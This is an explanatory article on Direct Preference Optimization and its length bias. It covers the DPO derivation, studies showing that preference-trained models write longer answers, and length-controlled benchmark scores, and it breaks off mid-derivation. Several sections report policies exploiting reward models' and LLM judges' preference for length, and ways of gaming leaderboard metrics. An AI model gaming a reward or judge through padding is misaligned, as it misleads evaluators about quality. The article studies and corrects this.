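# SimPO and the length-bias problem in Direct Preference Optimization

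## How does DPO train a model on preference pairs?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a human or an automated judge has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure developers had used to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Other developers adopted DPO quickly. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, had been trained partly with DPO.

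Models trained with DPO often write much longer answers than the training data would explain. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) changes how the training loss scores an answer and removes the second, frozen model that DPO requires. Both the length problem and the proposed fix depend on how a language model assigns a probability to a whole answer.

### The probability of a response

A language model handles text in tokens, short pieces such as a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what comes before it, and taking logs turns the product into a sum:

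$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and the response has three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Natural log |
|---|---|---|
| bright | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| blue | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| . | 0.8 | −0.22 |
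| Whole response | 0.16 (product) | −1.83 (sum) |

The average log-probability per token, which SimPO uses in place of DPO's sum, is −1.83 / 3 = −0.61. Because the log of a probability is never positive, each additional token either lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, but it can raise or lower the average.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Preference training usually starts from an SFT model, which developers have already trained on good example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example in the preference data has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where $w$ and $l$ stand for "winning" and "losing". Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue." and the rejected response is "green."

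Developers collect comparisons because people are bad at giving absolute scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that raters struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are noisy too, and when choosing among four texts, the researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

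Learning from noisy choices takes some assumption about how the choices arise. RLHF and DPO normally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sports results. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

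The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and DPO's derivation depends on this.

DPO assumes that one shared reward function gives each response a single score, but real preferences do not always fit this assumption. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that people's choices can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no single score per response can reproduce, and that annotators with different tastes do not share one reward function.

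### The objective that DPO shares with RLHF

In RLHF, developers first fit a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$, by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of the choices in the data. They then train the language model, now the policy $\pi_\theta$, to produce responses that score highly. Maximising the score alone goes wrong. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy under enough pressure drifts towards strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting:

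$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log-ratio between the two models:

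$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model agree exactly, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), token-level implementations usually give the reward once, at the end of the response, but apply the penalty to each token separately.

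According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the constant β determines "how much reward is needed to justify departing" from the starting model by a given distance. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty both to keep the reward model within its range and to preserve variety in the output. In their style experiments, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked raters to judge only style.

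Optimising this objective is computationally demanding. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), samples new responses from the policy throughout training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPO also needs an additional "critic" network to estimate how good the policy's output will be, which increases memory use and computation.

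### From the objective to a loss without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues begin with a result that was already known: for any fixed reward $r$, the best policy under the RLHF objective has a closed form. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

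Now define a new distribution, which reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x).$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With these definitions, the expression to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

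For example, suppose "blue" and "green" are the only possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, rewards 1 and 0, and β = 1. The reweighted values are 0.6 × *e* = 1.63 and 0.4, which sum to $Z$ = 2.03, so the optimal policy gives "blue" a probability of 0.80 and "green" 0.20. With β = 10, the penalty dominates and the probability of "blue" rises only to 0.62. With β = 0.1, it rises above 0.9999.

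For a real language model the formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the toy case with β = 1, the log-ratio of "blue" is log(0.80/0.60) = 0.29 and log $Z$ is 0.71, which add up to the reward of 1. The term with $Z$ is still out of reach in practice, but it depends only on the prompt and is therefore the same for both responses in a pair. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of two rewards, so the term cancels:

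$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Everything left in this expression is a probability that a language model can supply. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for β times a response's log-ratio, which is the difference $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. This quantity is the implicit reward. It plays the part of the reward model's score, though no separate reward model exists. The DPO loss is then

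$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward function can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Because that term is the same for every response to a given prompt, it affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

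The DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which was small even for 2023. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. That lead was modest, and DPO appealed to people at least as much because it was simple. It trains on a fixed dataset with an ordinary classification loss and requires no sampling during training.

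### What one training step does

Suppose β is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code, and the chosen response has a log-probability of −42 under the reference model and −40 under the policy. Its log-ratio is +2, and multiplying by β gives an implicit reward of 0.2. If the rejected response has gone from −35 to −38, its log-ratio is −3 and its reward is −0.3. The reward gap is 0.5, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted preference of 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. The policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one (−38 against −40), but the loss depends only on the changes relative to the reference model.

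The gradient shows how training responds to such a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket with the two gradients pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, and it fades once the gap is comfortably positive:

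| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, all log-ratios are zero, so every pair begins in the middle row. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can make the model's output degenerate.

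β has a second effect here, because it converts log-ratios into reward. A predicted preference of 0.90 takes a reward gap of 2.2, which means a difference of 22 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1 but only 4.4 at β = 0.5. A small β therefore lets the policy travel further from the reference model before the weight fades. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 for most other runs, and a 2024 version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range.

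The derivation describes the optimum, but may not describe the model during training. Raheja and Pochhi stress that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, whereas PPO applies the penalty throughout training. DPO's loss also constrains only the gap between two log-ratios, so both responses can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely.

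### A sum over tokens, and a second model

Since both log-probabilities are sums, the implicit reward is a sum as well:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Each token adds a small positive or negative log-ratio to the reward. DPO doesn't divide the total by the number of tokens, so a response's length can affect the reward.

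For each pair, DPO needs four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Meng and colleagues count the extra memory and computation among DPO's drawbacks. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, and Hugging Face's software includes this option. However, the SFT model that generated the data is not always available to serve as the reference. Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for their dialogue experiments, so they made a substitute by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on only the chosen responses.

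## How much longer do preference-trained models write, and is the extra length better?

RLHF was making models write longer answers before DPO existed. Researchers noticed this but largely dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length accounted for most of PPO's apparent improvement on two of their three datasets.

### A reward for length alone

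They trained Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on datasets that get their preference labels in different ways:

- In WebGPT, human raters compared long-form answers to general questions (about 19,600 examples).
- In Stack, the pairs are answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the chosen response (100,000 pairs).
- In RLCD, software generated both responses to a conversation and produced the rejected one by adding an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" (40,000 pairs).

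For each dataset, they fitted a reward model, ran PPO, and compared the resulting model with the SFT model on 500 held-out prompts. They judged the answers with AlpacaFarm, a toolkit that simulates annotators by asking OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against the SFT model.

| Model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
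| SFT model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| PPO with the learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with a reward for length only | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO with a reward for length only, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

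Ordinary PPO made answers longer on every dataset and more than doubled their length on WebGPT. To separate the effect of length from other changes, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin. If PPO had taught the model to write better answers of a given length, rewards should have risen within the bins. Gains within the bins made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift toward longer answers.

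The 2% figure is somewhat unreliable because the SFT and PPO answers on WebGPT hardly overlapped in length, which leaves few bins to compare. With three times the KL penalty, answers stayed closer to the SFT lengths, and the gain within bins rose to 15% of the total, still a small share. Stack may look better partly because its SFT answers were already near the maximum length the experiment allowed, so answers could not get much longer.

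Next, the researchers dropped the reward model and gave PPO a score that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The score depends only on an answer's length. An answer of exactly $L$ tokens scores 1, and an answer half that long scores 0.5. The target $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On every dataset, models trained on this score had win rates within two percentage points of those trained on the learned reward.

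Other results in the table suggest that the simulated annotators don't simply pick the longer answer. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only PPO model, but won only 48% of the time. Removing the KL penalty also produced longer answers with lower win rates on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters because repetitive filler is improbable under the SFT model, so a policy that has to write more while staying close to that model writes more descriptively. If they are right, training for length improved the answers a little, and the learned reward models added almost no further improvement.

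Their sample answers include both useful and useless additions. When asked which of several mixtures a strong magnet will separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups, while the PPO model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and then explained at length why the other options were wrong. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO model wrote a paragraph about pain, safety, personal preference and medical conditions, and concluded that it was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort".

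### Why the reward models favoured long answers

The preference data slightly favoured longer answers. The longer answer was the chosen one 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models rewarded length much more strongly. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, the average correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

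To find out how a mild preference for longer answers became a strong one, the researchers tracked each training pair over several epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). The reward models stayed nearly undecided on most pairs. Where they were confident and right, the chosen answer was usually the longer one, and where they were confident and wrong, the chosen answer was usually the shorter one. The reward models may therefore have learned a rule about length from a minority of easy pairs and little from the harder ones. The accuracy figures fit this account. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the chosen answer only 61.5% of the time, not far above the 56% from always picking the longer answer.

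The length bias was hard to remove. Changes to PPO, such as a stronger KL penalty, a deduction for length or leaving out very long samples, mostly made answers shorter than standard PPO did. But some of these runs failed to train, and every successful run still produced longer answers than the SFT model. The researchers also balanced the data so that the chosen response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. On RLCD, this lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.67 to 0.62.

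On Stack, though, balancing worked well. The PPO model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and beat the standard PPO model 57% of the time. Scores from a separate reward model for harmlessness correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), probably because a short refusal is often harmless, and PPO with that reward didn't lengthen answers. So whether preference training lengthens answers depends on what the labels reward and on how easily a model can pick up length as a shortcut.

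### DPO answers are about twice as long as the data

DPO also makes outputs longer, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit and samples no new text during training. In a smaller experiment on the same datasets, Singhal and colleagues found that DPO raised the average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were all smaller than PPO's.

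Park and colleagues studied DPO directly. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, with β set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. They then sampled 256 answers from each trained model. In both datasets the chosen responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones:

| Dataset | Chosen: mean (median) | Rejected: mean (median) | Difference in means |
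|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 79.6 tokens (57) | 75.7 tokens (51) | 3.9 tokens, or 5% |
| TL;DR | 37.9 tokens (36) | 35.2 tokens (34) | 2.7 tokens, or 8% |

These gaps are small compared with the variation within each dataset, where the standard deviation is about 74 tokens for HH and 14 for TL;DR. Yet DPO's answers were on average about twice as long as the responses in the data, and many had lengths that were rare in the data. Smaller values of β, which allow more drift from the reference model, led to longer answers.

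In a two-epoch run on HH with β = 0.1, the answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. For the rest of training, the answers kept getting longer and the policy kept moving away from the reference model, but the win rate didn't improve.

Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which score well with a judge that favors length, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. A parallel run with a length penalty kept improving throughout, which supports this explanation. Even without it, the later part of the DPO run is evidence that the extra length did not make the answers better, because GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers and still did not rate DPO's answers higher as they grew.

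Park and colleagues also tested the implicit reward, which can score answers that DPO never trained on. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset. On answers that the trained policies had written themselves, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the reward across runs of standard DPO and runs with the length penalty, a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68. They conclude that DPO's reward, like an ordinary reward model, looks sound on familiar text but becomes biased on text unlike the training data.

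Some of that correlation probably comes from summing over tokens. When the policy generates the text, each token's log-ratio is positive on average, because the policy tends to generate tokens to which it assigns higher probability than the reference model does. A longer answer adds up more of these terms. The test therefore shows that DPO's reward is higher for the policy's longer answers, but it can't separate a learned preference for length from the effect of the sum. Either way, ranking a model's answers by implicit reward tends to favor longer ones.

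### When a model labels its own training data

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model to produce more preference data. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, labelled the answer with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and ran DPO again on the new pairs. Each further round repeats the procedure with the latest model.

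In the first set of self-labelled pairs, the chosen response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one, or about 170 English words. The first round of DPO had made the model a labeller heavily biased toward longer responses, even though it trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose pairs are almost balanced in length. This is much what Park and colleagues' test would predict. Taking the best and worst of 16 answers exaggerates the gap, since two randomly chosen answers would differ less, but the next round trains on these extreme pairs.

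Chen and colleagues point out that length bias can reinforce itself. A long answer that gets a high reward becomes a chosen response, the next round of training makes such answers more likely, and the new model then generates even longer candidates. They measured length after one round, so they document the bias that would drive this loop but not its growth over many rounds. They easily closed the gap at the labelling stage by subtracting a small amount of reward per character before ranking the answers, which changed the average length difference from 1,031 characters to −21.

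In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) deliberately added length bias to the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on versions of UltraFeedback in which the chosen response was far longer than the rejected one in 30% or 50% of the pairs. DPO's answers averaged 407 tokens with 30% biased pairs and 418 with 50%, and they were longer than the SFT model's answers on 57% and 61% of the test prompts. GPT-4 preferred them to the SFT answers only 36% and 35% of the time. However, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels wrote even longer answers (450 and 472 tokens) and won 57% and 58% of its comparisons. The fact that a model writes more is therefore not enough to predict whether a judge will like its answers.

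All of these length measurements come from policies with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters. Park and colleagues note that they didn't vary model size, and they leave open how the effect changes with scale.

### Judges tend to prefer longer answers

Most of the win rates above come from language models acting as judges. If the judge is biased toward longer answers, a longer answer can win without being better.

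AlpacaEval 2, a popular automatic test for chat models, shows how large the effect can be. It has a fixed set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo supplies a baseline answer to each, the model under test supplies another, and a judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a user asks a model to write more or less. They added to the prompt either the instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible" or a request to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

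GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the verbose one. Claude 2.1's rose from 9.2% to 24.4%, putting it above the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 15.8% with no instruction about length. The leaderboard is a poor guide to which model is better, because a single sentence in the prompt can change the ranking.

Park and colleagues cite an even more extreme example from earlier work, in which the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models against an older OpenAI model correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in their answers. Correlations like this don't prove that the judges were wrong, because more capable models may also give more information. The prompt experiment is stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself, though some of the detailed answers may have been better than the concise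 ones.

AlpacaEval didn't control for length at first because the human raters in its data also tended to prefer longer answers. But once developers started using the test as a leaderboard, according to Dubois and colleagues, systems could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. A mild preference for detail does little harm until developers select models by their win rates, when it can become a serious flaw.

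### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction, the length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. They calculate it by fitting a logistic regression to AlpacaEval's existing judgements, so it requires no new answers or judgements.

For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer $y_m$ to the baseline's answer $y_b$:

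$$p(y_m \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{a_m - a_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{c_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{s_m}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(k_m - k_b)\, d_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg).$$

The model term is the tested model's advantage on every instruction. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, where $d_x$ is the difficulty and $k$ is each model's sensitivity to it. In the length term, $s_m$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $c_m$ measures how strongly length affects the tested model's chances. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred.

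After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and average what remains over all the instructions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(a_m - a_b + (k_m - k_b)\, d_x\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a hypothetical model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 1, ignoring the instruction term. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76. The sum is then 0.36, and the predicted win rate is 59%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the predicted win rate is 40%, so the model wins more than half its comparisons only because it writes more.

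The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 40% into 60%. Dividing a raw win rate by length would usually lose these properties.

The correction made the scores much less sensitive to the concise and verbose prompts:

| Model | Raw win rate: verbose / standard / concise | LC win rate: verbose / standard / concise |
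|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 / 50.0 / 22.9 | 51.6 / 50.0 / 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 / 18.3 / 13.7 | 23.2 / 23.7 / 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 / 15.8 / 9.4 | 33.8 / 30.2 / 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 / 15.7 / 9.2 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 / 9.2 / 7.4 | 22.0 / 19.3 / 15.8 |

It also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. A Mistral model that Snorkel had trained with DPO, which gave some of the longest answers near the top of the table, went from 34.9% to 30.0% and fell eight places. The biggest drops in rank were generally among preference-trained open models, as one would expect if their developers had been gaining wins through longer answers.

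To check the rankings against human opinion, Dubois and colleagues compared them with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 with raw win rates to 0.98 with LC win rates. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the raw correlation was already high, so the prompt experiment is a better reason to trust the correction.

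Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the two scores can give conflicting results for the same change. They trained Zephyr 7B, an open model already trained with DPO, for one more round on self-labelled pairs and varied how heavily the labelling penalised length. In half the runs, they also mixed in an equal share of the original preference data.

| Training pairs | Length penalty in the labels | Average answer (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
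|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labelled only | None | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| Self-labelled only | Closes the length gap | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Self-labelled only | Twice as strong | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Half original data | None | 2,600 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| Half original data | Closes the length gap | 1,848 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| Half original data | Twice as strong | 1,185 | 10.8% | 14.9% |

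With half original data, the run with the longest answers has the highest raw win rate, but a run with answers about 30% shorter has the highest LC win rate. With only self-labelled data, the moderate penalty gives the best result on both scores, so the extra length didn't help there even with a judge biased toward longer answers. Both scores fall when the penalty is too strong, presumably because very short answers leave out content, which the length correction can't make up for.

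### What the correction leaves in place

A regression can separate the effects of length and quality only if the two vary separately. If a model's answers exceed the baseline's by nearly the same large amount on every instruction, the length term is almost constant and can't be distinguished from the model term, which is also constant. A uniformly verbose model could therefore keep part of the advantage it gains from length. This may be one reason the verbose prompt still raises Claude 2.1's LC win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, although its detailed answers may also be better.

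Dubois and colleagues deliberately made the regression favour the model term in ambiguous cases like this by adding a mild penalty on large values of $c_m$. They wanted to stop developers from gaming the metric by cutting every answer to a few characters, except for very good ones about as long as the baseline's. Without the penalty, the regression attributes all the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When they tried this truncation on GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the LC win rate was 25.9%. The penalty reduced the LC win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one.

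Length is only one of the biases of language-model judges. They also tend to favour their own output and answers that contain lists, and an LC win rate corrects for neither bias. Some of what judges respond to may have little to do with substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

Finally, an LC win rate adjusts the score for length but doesn't make the answers shorter. A model can have an excellent LC win rate and still write twice as much as its users want, because the score estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. Testing whether a training method fixes the length problem therefore also requires measuring answer lengths.

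### Length control in Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard

Chatbot Arena has applied the same idea to human votes. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, treating each vote as a match between two models. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in answer length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry regression in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They divide each length difference by the combined length of the two answers, so a 20-token difference scores 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

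Length influenced people's votes more than any other style factor, and formatting had a much smaller effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Arena-Hard is an automatic benchmark from some of the same researchers, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). They selected 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, most of them technical, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The basic score does not correct for length, but a style-controlled version adds length and formatting to the regression, as Chatbot Arena does.

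Li, Chiang and colleagues tested the style control by giving Llama 3.1 70B different style instructions. Asking for more detail raised its basic score from 44.5 to 53.5, although the model itself hadn't changed. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7. Asking for heavy formatting barely changed the basic score (44.9) but lowered the style-controlled score to 34.9. They conclude that nobody can game the style-controlled scores through length or formatting. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tested a few instructions to existing models and not training aimed at the benchmark. Published Arena-Hard results are hard to compare without knowing which version they use, because asking for more detail can by itself raise an uncorrected score by nine points.

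Other rankings have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a human-preference ranking from September 2025 that controls for response length, formatting and loading time. Chatbot Arena has since extended its own method to the emotional tone of answers, though Arena's *Sentiment Control* warns that positive tone and answer quality may be inherently correlated.

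The same warning applies to length. All of these methods analyse votes after the fact, without assigning lengths to answers at random. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better. In that case, a regression that attributes the whole gain to length would remove real quality along with the padding. The three researchers hoped to settle the matter with randomised trials that vary length and formatting and measure how the votes change.

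## Why does DPO's log-ratio reward favour longer chosen responses?

A DPO-trained model may write long answers because the labels favour them, because the implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token, or because the policy writes text unlike the preference data and the reward behaves differently there. Researchers at first mostly blamed the labels. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li et al., 2024) argued that the loss itself depends on length, and *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai et al., 2024) reached the same conclusion with a different argument. Later writers treat the point as settled. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang et al., 2026) mentions it in a sentence of background, and the technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) gives it as the reason for averaging the log-ratios instead of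 summing them.

If annotators usually choose the longer answer, a policy that fits their choices will write longer answers, whether its reward is a sum or an average. But most datasets favour longer answers only slightly, and DPO lengthens answers even when that preference is nearly absent. Liu and colleagues trained six models with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose pairs are almost balanced in length, and the average AlpacaEval 2 answer grew in every case, by between 8% and 41%.

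DPO's reward is a sum over tokens, so it depends on response length. Greater length can raise or lower the reward, depending on whether training has made the responses more or less probable.

### A per-token term and a length term

Write $\delta_w$ for the chosen response's mean log-ratio per token, and $\delta_l$ for the rejected response's. Each implicit reward is then β times a length times a mean, and the reward gap is $\beta(|y_w|\,\delta_w - |y_l|\,\delta_l)$. The same gap can be written as

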